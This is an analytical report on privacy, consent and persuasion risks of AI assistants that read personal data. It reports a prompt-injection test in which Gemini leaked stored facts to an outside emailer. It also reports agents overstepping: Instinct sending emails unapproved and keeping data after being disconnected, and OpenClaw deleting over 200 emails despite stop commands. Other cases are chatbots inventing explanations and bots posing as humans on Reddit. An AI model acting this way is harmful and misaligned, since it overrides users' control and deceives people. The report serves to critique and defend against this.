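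In these tests, researchers supplied the memories, but commercial chatbots select what to store. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five of these chatbots in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika about everyday tasks without asking the chatbot to remember anything. The researchers then used new conversations to test what each chatbot had stored. ChatGPT had stored 81% of the attributes, including nearly all of the health information, compared with 31% for Claude.

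Chatbots may also store information by accident. In a second round, the invented people pasted in notes and emails whose wording happened to resemble a request to remember something. Copilot's share rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude began to store email addresses and phone numbers. The pasted text could as easily have been about someone other than the person pasting it.

Users could see only part of this. ChatGPT's memory page listed 40% of the attributes, but direct questions revealed about 71%. Gemini and Copilot listed none. Claude's page listed as much as direct questions revealed, so the gap is avoidable. Where there is a gap, a user who checks the page before letting an assistant write to an employer may wrongly conclude that it has no record of an old illness. All five chatbots still disclosed some attributes after the memories were deleted.

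### Does discretion make an assistant less useful?

An assistant that never mentioned anything personal would be safe but nearly useless. For example, Ana's manager does need to know that she can't come at ten. In several of the tests, agents that shared more of what a task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. In *CI-Work* the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4.

Sharma and colleagues found a stronger link when they had two assistants, each with its own user's memories, talk to each other. They tested seven fairly small models that anyone can download. The most useful model shared 46% of the necessary facts and leaked 4.7% of those it should have withheld. Another leaked only 0.8% but shared just 25% of the necessary facts. With about 147 facts in each profile, even a 5% leak rate can mean several disclosures in one conversation. Leaks rose by up to three times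 when the assistants exchanged six rounds of messages instead of one. That is a concern for assistants such as Muse that negotiate for their users, because negotiations rarely end after one round.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the link between ability and leaking is built into current systems. Goel and Gurevych's results don't support so strong a claim. Among their 15 agents, the link was weak enough to be due to chance, and Claude Opus 4.7 was useful while leaking fairly little. The link may be strong in small models and weaker in models whose makers have worked on the problem.

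Instructions can also reduce leaks while making messages more complete. Goel and Gurevych tried three privacy instructions on three models. The first limited the agent to information that the task directly required. The second was a short checklist, with questions such as whether an item was necessary and suited the recipient. The third required the agent to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing anything. Agents leaked in 51.7% of the tasks they attempted without instructions, and in 19.0%, 15.8% and 16.2% with the three instructions respectively. Naming the recipient also raised the share of messages that included everything necessary from 63% to 86%, probably because an agent that has worked out what the recipient needs is less likely to leave it out.

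The instructions may not work as well elsewhere. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* cites earlier research in which restrictive instructions tended to make models withhold information indiscriminately instead of judging each case. Goel and Gurevych tested only three models, and even their best result had leaks in roughly one in six attempted tasks. But the instructions take almost no effort to add, so there is little excuse for leaving something like them out of an assistant that sends messages.

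Defenders of connected assistants can also argue that more context makes an assistant more discreet. Ana's earlier emails may show her assistant that her manager has heard nothing about her illness, or that she told him everything last week. An assistant that sees only her calendar has to guess. An experiment by Goel and Gurevych supports this argument. A separate model that was not told the task removed sensitive items from finished drafts. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of messages that included everything necessary fell from 63% to 23%, because the filter also deleted things the recipient needed. Automatic checks on outgoing messages, such as the one in Anthropic's Duet, will have the same problem unless they take into account whom a message is for and why.

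However, the instruction to name the recipient made the agents consider the reader without giving them any new personal data. Knowing that Nora is a colleague helps an assistant to be discreet, but access to the vet's number only gives it something else to leak. A mailbox contains both kinds of information, so a company can't easily provide one without the other. Goel and Gurevych also found that agents leaked about as often without screenshots of the apps as with them, and they attribute the leaks to the large amount of material from different apps that the agent has to sort through.

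"AirGapAgent" describes a more cautious design that limits the information that reaches the model. A model cannot pass on a fact it never received, but something still has to decide which facts a task requires. This is easy for Ana's email, because the assistant needs only the times when she is free. It is much harder for an open-ended job such as "watch my accounts and tell me what matters".

### When outsiders mislead the assistant

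In all the cases so far, the assistant made its own mistakes, but incoming messages can also mislead it. Connecting a mailbox lets anyone who knows the address send text to the model. If the assistant has private data and can send messages, that text can trick it into disclosing the data to a stranger.

The weakness was still present in a major product in the summer of 2026. In a proof of concept by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini sent an outside email recipient 31.9% of the stored facts the researchers targeted. Over repeated attempts, 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and a family's rejection of a gay son or daughter. Official identifiers were much better protected, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. The researchers tried this only with Gemini because the other four chatbots did not complete such tasks on their own. The test doesn't establish that the others are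 safe or measure how often real attackers succeed. It does show that requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends anything is one of the best protections.

Some businesses have decided not to take the risk. JPMorgan Chase will not let agents into customer accounts, and Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, according to the Fortune article *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026). Amazon may also have commercial reasons.

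### What happened with Muse

The clearest public evidence from a widely used product concerns Muse, Meta's AI agent, which people had downloaded more than 10 million times by mid-November. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour since the September launch. One employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it showed him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the money was someone else's. Others received messages about childcare they had not requested and orders they had not placed.

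Meta says that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it has dealt with them. A member of the company's AI team blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. Ma's article treats the stray messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other users. If they were invented, no bank data leaked, but the user had no way to tell. An assistant that makes up private facts to start a conversation can alarm people.

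In a better documented case, an employee's Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, a messaging service. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters and staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested this and found that Muse could retrieve the text of Signal messages from notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, it retrieved them using screenshots and settings meant for people with disabilities.

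Muse read the messages after the user's own device had decrypted them, as any program with the same permissions could, so it did not have to break the encryption. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. It also pointed out that employees have different versions of Muse from the public's. According to Ma, the company said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which conflicts with the colleague's account. Two dozen posts from people whose job includes finding faults can't show how common such incidents are, but the Reuters test makes it hard to dismiss this one as a misunderstanding.

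The sister sent a personal message to one person through Signal, which people choose because nobody else can read what they write. In terms of contextual integrity, the assistant added a recipient and so changed the conditions under which she had shared the message. Even if the employee had agreed to every permission, her sister had not, and nothing in Signal would have shown the sister that an assistant was also reading.

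## Who has to consent, and can they?

Meta and its employee disagreed about whether she had given Muse this access. Both accounts could be accurate, because a person can press "Allow" without giving morally meaningful consent. Consent separates a cleaner from an intruder, but only if the person giving it knows roughly who is coming in and what they will do.

### What valid consent needs

Doctors, lawyers and philosophers word the conditions differently, but most lists include the five below. The last column applies them to a standing permission to read and send someone's email.

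| Condition | What it requires | Standing permission to read and send email |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The person learns what the other party will do | Easy for the access itself, hard for each later use of it |
| Understanding | They grasp what this means for them | Doubtful, since few people remember what ten years of email contain |
| Freedom | They can refuse without an unreasonable penalty | Usually met at home, less clearly at work |
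| Specificity | They agree to something in particular | Weak, because "send" covers both a thank-you note and a resignation |
| Withdrawal | They can stop, and stopping has an effect | Depends on what happens to the copies |

People can be told what an assistant has access to without understanding what that access allows. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table* reports that Anita Kirkovska, an early tester of the assistant Instinct, was worried when it took a sign-up code from email to complete a booking on Resy, a restaurant reservation site. Websites send such codes to check that the person signing up controls the mailbox, so an assistant that reads the mailbox can pass that check on many other sites too. The words "can read your email" imply this, but users have to stop and work it out.

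Freedom is usually the easiest condition of consent to meet, since nobody forces an adult to install a personal assistant. It is harder to meet when an employer chooses the assistant, or when refusing one permission disables everything else.

### Agreeing to acts that nobody can foresee

One January evening, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked a bot to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The bot worked on it while he slept, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026). Heyneman had clearly agreed to the goal, but he could not have listed the people the bot might write to or what it might offer them.

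Standing permission can be valid without specifying each act it allows. A patient who agrees to an operation also lets the surgeon deal with unexpected bleeding without waking them to ask. The patient knows what kind of thing surgeons do, even without knowing exactly what this surgeon will do, and the surgeon has to answer for going beyond that.

An assistant's makers can't list in advance everything it will do either, because its actions depend on messages that haven't arrived yet, some of them from strangers. But the makers can test the assistant and estimate how often it goes wrong. With that estimate, a user could accept the risk much as a patient accepts a small chance of infection. An assistant that sends 20 emails a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand will make about seven serious mistakes a year. Some people would accept that rate for the time the assistant saves,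 but a divorce lawyer probably wouldn't.

People can consent to acts they don't foresee, as long as they can foresee the range of things the assistant might do. "File my newsletters" makes that range clear, but "handle my inbox" barely limits it. Instinct's terms of service, as reproduced by testers, let the assistant enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, which sets almost no limit on what the user has agreed to. Users can accept risks only for themselves, not for another patient who loses a clinic slot as a result.

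### The Instinct case

Instinct is an AI assistant made by Spear Street Technology, a startup led by Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at the AI company Sierra. In August 2026 only invited testers could use it. They messaged it by text or WhatsApp and could give it access to their email, calendar, messages, location and screen. One wrote that it "feels like magic". On August 24 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that some testers also had serious complaints, which The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) describes in detail.

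The first complaint came from Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures. She wrote that Instinct had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told it that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) dates this to August 21. The email did no damage, but Stanton objected because the decision to send it was hers. Requiring consent protects people's control over such decisions, as well as protecting them from harm.

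Hours after Claire Vo, who had founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the bot said it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The AI Downside notes that old copies would explain the summary, so it does not show that Instinct was still collecting new mail. Chatbots also invent explanations of how they work, so the bot's answer is weak evidence of how the company stored her emails. The summary is much better evidence that copies remained after she disconnected it.

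According to Peter Yang, a product designer, Instinct refused to erase its copies of his Gmail messages when he asked, although the company later added a control for deleting them. The AI Downside argues that sending is worse than reading because a user can always decide later that the assistant has seen too much, whereas nobody can take back an email. Vo's and Yang's experiences count against the claim about reading, because a user who changes their mind can reverse it only if the company deletes what it has read.

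Testers also circulated screenshots of the terms, which included a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, modify and publish users' materials, and to train models on them. Any online service needs some permission to copy users' files in order to process them, but that permission doesn't need to outlast the account. Because users cannot revoke this licence, it fails the condition that consent can be withdrawn.

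Instinct did not answer TechCrunch before publication. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously, and it made changes to prevent some actions, according to the AI Incident Database. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has a revision date of August 26, two days after TechCrunch's report. It limits the use of Gmail data more than the terms do, ruling out advertising and model training with information from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. The training exception covers information "received directly from Google Workspace", so it is unclear whether an email is still exempt if it appears in a screen capture.

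Instinct trains on other data by default. Users can opt out of future training, but Instinct may keep using models it has already trained on their information. It may also train on anything flagged for safety review. The policy treats revoking access and deleting data as separate steps, so someone who only disconnects Google, as Vo did, can't assume that the copies are gone.

Instinct continued to send unapproved emails after August. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes still deciding what to say in a draft reply to a company's press representative that autumn when Instinct sent it. Again, nothing bad followed. Bhatia had also gained a good deal from Instinct, including insurance quotes, a morning rundown of important emails and an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor would make within the budget. With the wedding approaching, Bhatia had not been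 getting around to many important emails. Someone who knows the faults can still reasonably decide that such help is worth the risk.

The case rests on accounts from a handful of people, mostly investors and technology professionals posting on social media, so we can't tell from it how often Instinct acts without approval. The case did little visible damage to the company. By late September, Instinct had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*), four times the valuation reported in August.

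### When the purpose changes later

Someone who gives a neighbour a key to feed the cat has not agreed to let the neighbour photograph the rooms. Similarly, people who let software read their email agree to this for some purpose, and a company can change the purpose without changing what the software can access.

In June 2017 Google promised not to scan personal Gmail accounts, or use their contents, to personalise ads, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares Google's privacy policy before and after a change on October 16, 2026. The old version ruled out personalised ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The new version makes an exception for users who have let another Google service use that content, if that service carries personalised ads.

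The exception mainly concerns Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Google Search and the Gemini assistant draw on a person's connected apps. For example, if a user asks about a hotel booking, Search might find the details in an email and suggest things to do nearby. According to the most detailed account, *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) by the Taiwan-based community anoni.net, connecting once opens Gmail and Photos to all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights and News.

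Google says that connecting apps is entirely optional and that it will not base ads directly on the inbox or photo library. But according to its help page, Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos to personalise what people see, and "That same info may be used to show you ads". Google adds that advertisers do not get access to the inbox, and that it does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion. Those are real protections, but if an email about a marathon leads to an ad for running shoes, it makes little difference to the runner whether Google used the email or a summary of it.

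The change is hardest to defend in the case of people who had already connected their accounts. Someone who connected Gmail in September agreed to better travel suggestions under a policy that ruled out ads based on Gmail. In October, the same connection began to allow those ads. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) points out that people who are happy for Google to use their information to answer a question may not want it used to choose advertisements.

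In Google's defence, it published the new wording, keeps an archive of old versions and lets people disconnect. Notice with a chance to leave is better than nothing, but some people stay because they never read the policy. Saved data may also remain in a user's Search history after they disconnect the app or delete the original email. Google could have left ads switched off for existing connections until each user turned them on.

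Several similar promises make the position harder to understand. Google's *Privacy in Gmail with Gemini* (April 2026) says that any access users grant Gemini in Gmail "is for isolated tasks" and that Gemini in Gmail does not retain their data. That promise covers Gemini working inside Gmail, not connecting Gmail to Search, and few users are likely to distinguish the two.

### People who never signed up

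Stanton could disconnect her mailbox from the assistant, but the people who had written to her could not, and they probably did not know it was reading their emails.

The argument that a user's correspondents must consent starts from the fact that people choose who reads their messages. A woman who tells her brother about a miscarriage has chosen him, and under the norms of contextual integrity he may know the news but not pass it on freely. If he connects his mailbox to an assistant, a company receives a copy of her message. She gains nothing from this, cannot see that it has happened and has no setting to prevent it. Encryption does not help once her brother's own software passes the message on. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, makes this objection in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has "profound" issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*. In Whittaker's view, even an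 agent that only summarises incoming messages is "almost certainly" sending them to a cloud server.

Refusing to use an assistant gives people little protection, because the people they correspond with may use it. If someone corresponds with 50 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of using a particular assistant, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each person's chance rises to 10%, the chance that at least one uses it exceeds 99%.

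The usual reply is that a human secretary reads the same mail. Nobody who writes to a hospital director expects to be asked before a secretary reads the letter, and the director may also show it to a spouse or a lawyer. A blind person may have a friend read letters aloud. If every correspondent had to agree, anyone who sent an unwanted advertisement could prevent the recipient from using a spam filter. Recipients have a legitimate interest in getting help with their messages, and it would be unfair to require every sender's permission for that help.

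The comparison holds when software only sorts or summarises mail for the person who received it. It begins to fail when the company behind the software has its own uses for the mail. A secretary works for the person whose letters they open, and would lose the job for copying them to improve a rival business or to sell advertising. An assistant may belong to a company that does both. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between training models on messages and processing them. The sister might not mind if software reads her message to remind someone to reply, but might mind very much if a company keeps it to train a model.

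An AI assistant also differs from a secretary in scale. A secretary sees one employer's letters and forgets most of them. An assistant with millions of users may hold both sides of a conversation, along with what five other friends wrote about the same person, so it could have a fairly full picture of someone who never opened an account. Few people ever gave a secretary their private messages from relatives, so the norm for office mail does not settle what should happen to a family chat.

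Google's new arrangement shows the limits of an email recipient's consent. When people use Search with connected apps, Google trains its models on summaries and excerpts from relevant emails, according to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy*. The summary of a very short email may be the whole email. If the recipient asks for a restaurant suggestion, a friend's two-line message could become training material even if the friend never agreed to it.

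Third parties have different claims depending on their position. A relative who adds a therapy appointment to the family calendar expects the family to see it, and if one member connects that calendar to an assistant, everyone on it is affected. An employee who connects a work mailbox exposes confidential information that belongs to the employer and its clients. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software and so benefits from such worries, expects employees to do this regardless of company policy. People whom the assistant contacts can refuse to deal with it, but only if they know what it is. The press representative who received Bhatia's unfinished reply could not tell that Bhatia had not sent it.

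A chatbot company cannot in practice ask every third party for consent, so it should accept limits on what it does with their words. Using a message to help its recipient is defensible without the sender's consent, but the company needs more than the recipient's agreement to use the message for training or advertising.

### Making permission mean more

The most direct remedy is to require approval for each act, which would have let both Stanton and Bhatia stop their emails. But people who see the same question forty times a day stop reading it and press yes.

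Horvitz's rule for when software should act can account for users who approve requests without reading them. As before, *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, *b* the gain if they do, *c* the loss if they don't, and *a* the loss from interrupting them to ask. Let *q* be the share of requests the user reads, and assume that they approve the rest. Asking is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c* − *a*. Take an email that the user wants with a probability of 0.9, with the earlier values of 5 for *b*, 100 for *c* and 0.5 for *a*. If the user reads every request, asking is worth 4. If they read 60% of requests, it is worth nothing, and if they read 50%, it is worth −1, so the assistant would do better not to write the email. If they read none, it is worth −6, slightly worse than the −5.5 for sending without asking, because the user suffers the interruption as well as the mistakes.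 Trivial questions therefore make asking less useful, because they use up the attention that important ones need.

Users have to answer fewer requests for approval if they can give permission for a whole type of act. Since August 2026, for instance, users have been able to let Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approving each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). In *AI should earn the right to hit send*, Reynar (2026) suggests that businesses give such permission gradually. The owner approves every reply to customers at first, then lets the software send the kinds it keeps getting right. Reynar writes for a company that sells such software, but the idea is sound, because the owner sees what kinds of replies the software writes before agreeing to let it send them alone.

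But a good record has to be long. If 50 replies in a row are right, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct replies in a row, and they count only if the owner read them. Replies also have to be grouped by their consequences. "Replies that confirm a delivery date" is a useful type, but "replies" is far too broad.

Whether an agent keeps to a user's limits also depends on where the software stores them. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent was working on the inbox of Yue, a safety director at Meta. The agent condensed its record of their conversation to save space and lost her safety instruction. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails while she typed commands such as "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone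 and had to run to her computer. The agent later saved a new rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But that rule is also only text that the model has to read and follow. A setting outside the model that blocks it from deleting emails would still work if the text were lost.

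Expiry dates deal with permissions that people have forgotten. If connections had expired after three months, Google would have had to show each connected user its new terms at the next renewal. But people may click through renewal requests as carelessly as any others, and an assistant watching for an insurance deadline might lose access the week before it. Short expiry periods suit permission to make payments or send messages better than permission to read low-risk data.

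Activity logs help people notice that something has gone wrong, which they must do before they can withdraw consent. The software that carries out the actions should produce the log, since a model's own account of its work can be false. A log cannot undo a sent email, and a detailed log of everything an assistant has read is one more sensitive record to protect.

Withdrawing consent has little effect unless the stored data is deleted. The simplest design would ask users, when they disconnect, whether to erase the stored copies too, including memories and inferences as well as the emails themselves. Someone also has to check that deletion works, because personal facts survived it in Jarin and colleagues' audit. Removing someone's influence from a trained model is much harder, which is a reason to ask before training instead of offering an opt-out later. Deletion also protects correspondents,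 even if they never knew the copy existed.

### What people accept after discussion

A deliberative poll tries to find out what people would think if they had more time than they take to tap "Allow" in a hurry. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one in 2023, the Meta Community Forum on Generative AI Chatbots, with 393 participants in the United States.

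*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists the proposals and uses them in its own experiment. Several proposals describe one practice with and without a safeguard.

| Practice | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Making chatbots as humanlike as possible | The user may not know | The user knows |
| Using past conversations | The user may not know | The user knows, and in one version can also see and delete the history |
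| Using other data, such as online activity | No mention of permission | The user gives permission |
| Helping someone with their human relationships | The other person does not know | The other person knows |

In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each gave their views on one topic, from chatbots to tax and voting. Most then discussed it with one of six language models for about ten minutes, while a control group talked about travel. Of those who discussed the chatbot proposals, 43.8% said the conversation had changed their views, and individual answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift as they had in the forum, while the control group showed no such pattern.

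These figures measure how far people moved, not which practices they came to favour. Still, if ten minutes of discussion changes the minds of more than two in five people, consent given during installation is poor evidence of a settled view. Opinions became slightly more varied among people who talked to a chatbot and moved closer together in the forum, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Discussion with other people may therefore affect opinions in a way that discussion with a chatbot does not.

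Even a clear majority could not consent for those who disagree, but it could justify a default setting, such as keeping extra data sources off until a user turns them on. The proposals about data concern the user's own conversations and online activity, while a mailbox also contains other people's messages. The question about relationships comes closer to the position of third parties. Respondents may one day write with a chatbot's help or receive a message written that way, so they have reason to consider both sides.

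## What harms appear only when the three are combined?

People who receive a message from a chatbot can protect themselves by being wary of a machine, waiting to answer until they have had time to think, and noticing when the message doesn't fit their circumstances. A chatbot that passes as human weakens their wariness because they think a person is writing to them. If it can also act unasked, it can choose when to write and reach people who never opened it. If it can also read their personal data, it can write a message that fits their circumstances.

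| Properties present | An example of harm |
|---|---|
| Passes as human | A tenant tells a "letting agent" about her divorce, hoping for sympathy that software can't give |
| Proactive | An app keeps messaging a student who is trying to revise for an exam |
| Reads personal data | Asked to explain a late report, an assistant tells the user's manager about a clinic visit |
| Passes as human and is proactive | An invented woman invites a confused man to a flat that doesn't exist |
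| Passes as human and reads personal data | A widow writes to a stranger on a dating site, whose replies borrow her late husband's phrases from her old emails |
| Proactive and reads personal data | An assistant sees a low bank balance and, unasked, cancels an insurance policy that the user still needs |
| All three | On the day of a patient's scan, a "nurse" writes to offer her an expensive and useless treatment |

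The harm in the last row becomes much less likely if any one of the three properties is missing. Software without access to the patient's data would have no record of the scan, and software that could not act unasked would have to wait for her to write. If she knew that the nurse was a program, she would probably call the hospital before paying.

Few of the harms that come from combining the three are new kinds of harm. Con artists have always posed as someone else, chosen when to approach their victims and studied them beforehand, and a dishonest clerk could use a patient's file to do the same. But a con artist may need hours to prepare for each victim, while software can write a different message to everyone on a long list.

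### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a real-world test of the combination took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users on the discussion site Reddit. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had language models write replies and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

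1. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three groups. In the generic group, the model saw only the post. In the personalised group, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third group, a model trained on comments that had won deltas imitated the forum's style.
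3. The model wrote 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply, which appeared after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

The personalised group had all three properties to some degree. The accounts passed as people, joined discussions whose authors had not asked for a machine's input, and used personal data, though only from public posts.

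Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those in the forum's style, compared with 3% of replies written by people. According to the draft, no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

The comparison with people probably overstates the bots' advantage. The 3% covers every direct reply, including careless ones, while each bot's reply was the best of 16. The personalised and generic replies still did better than about 96% of experienced members who had already won many deltas, so the bots did argue well. But the researchers had to drop posts that users later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, but that count includes many comments the draft left out. A delta also doesn't show whether the poster still held the new opinion a week later.

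Much of the anger concerned what the accounts claimed about themselves. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% and references to other people's identities in 46%. The second figure includes general remarks about groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so it is a weaker measure of how often the bots aimed at an individual.

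The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, yet they approved the use of an invented rape victim. Human approval is a limited safeguard because it stops only what the person approving thinks is wrong.

The researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. This defence is stronger for the arguments than for the life stories. Readers can judge an argument about teachers' pay on its merits, whoever wrote it, but if they give weight to a stranger's account of being raped, they are relying on the stranger's honesty, because they can't check it.

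The forum's moderators objected that nobody had asked them. They had helped other researchers, and they distinguished between observing members and "actively manipulating" them. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving unsuspecting people. However, a copy can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust harms even members who never received a reply from a bot.

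The profiling was a separate wrong. Members had written in public, but not so that somebody could compile their age, ethnicity and politics and use the result to change their minds. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for this step, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent".

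The university's position shifted. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the principal investigator. The university also told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and contact with the communities concerned before studies began. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility therefore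 lay with the researchers. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, apologised.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The personalised and generic replies differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance with so few posts. The small difference is surprising because people often assume that a chatbot with information about its audience will be much more persuasive.

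Early experiments supported the assumption. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Only some opponents received basic facts about the participant's background. When the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

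That result comes from a comparison that changes two things at once, because the opponent was a machine and also had the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. With the data, the odds of a participant agreeing more strongly with GPT-4 were 48.7% higher, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data may have made a large difference or none.

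*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation on a 100-point scale. The sample was large enough to detect small effects. Using personal data increased the change in agreement by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than 1 point with any of the three methods tested.

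Other factors mattered more. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasion. The successful methods put more checkable claims into the conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These methods also made the claims less accurate on average. Peter and colleagues mention a similar finding by Anthropic that its Claude 3 was most persuasive when allowed to invent information.

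The two studies don't really contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among 12 conditions, about 75 in each, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the British experiments. Their well-known figure also compares the AI with people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points is the difference between the AI with the data and the same AI without it.

Personal data may help so little because people explain what they think and why during a conversation, so a profile may add little that the model wouldn't learn anyway. How the model uses the data may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests this as a reason for the conflicting findings and cites research that recommends using personality and moral values over demographic facts. A mistaken profile can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals that fitted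 the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse in both.

None of these experiments gave the model access to anyone's email. Knowing that a woman is 45 and votes Conservative is not much help in arguing with her about rail fares, but knowing that her mother went into hospital yesterday could help a great deal in selling her a care plan. The experiments are good evidence that a short profile adds little to a political argument, but they leave open how much years of email and bank records would add to a sales pitch.

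Passing as human may not make a chatbot more convincing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more.

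Posing as human gives a chatbot access and a believable life story. Reddit's moderators would have removed a chatbot that identified itself as one, and no reader would have believed its claim to be a rape survivor.

### Persuasion in daily use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and it didn't reveal its instructions. The other participants kept the normal assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive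 conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a ballot question, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden campaign had little effect mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of participants in that group had encountered it.

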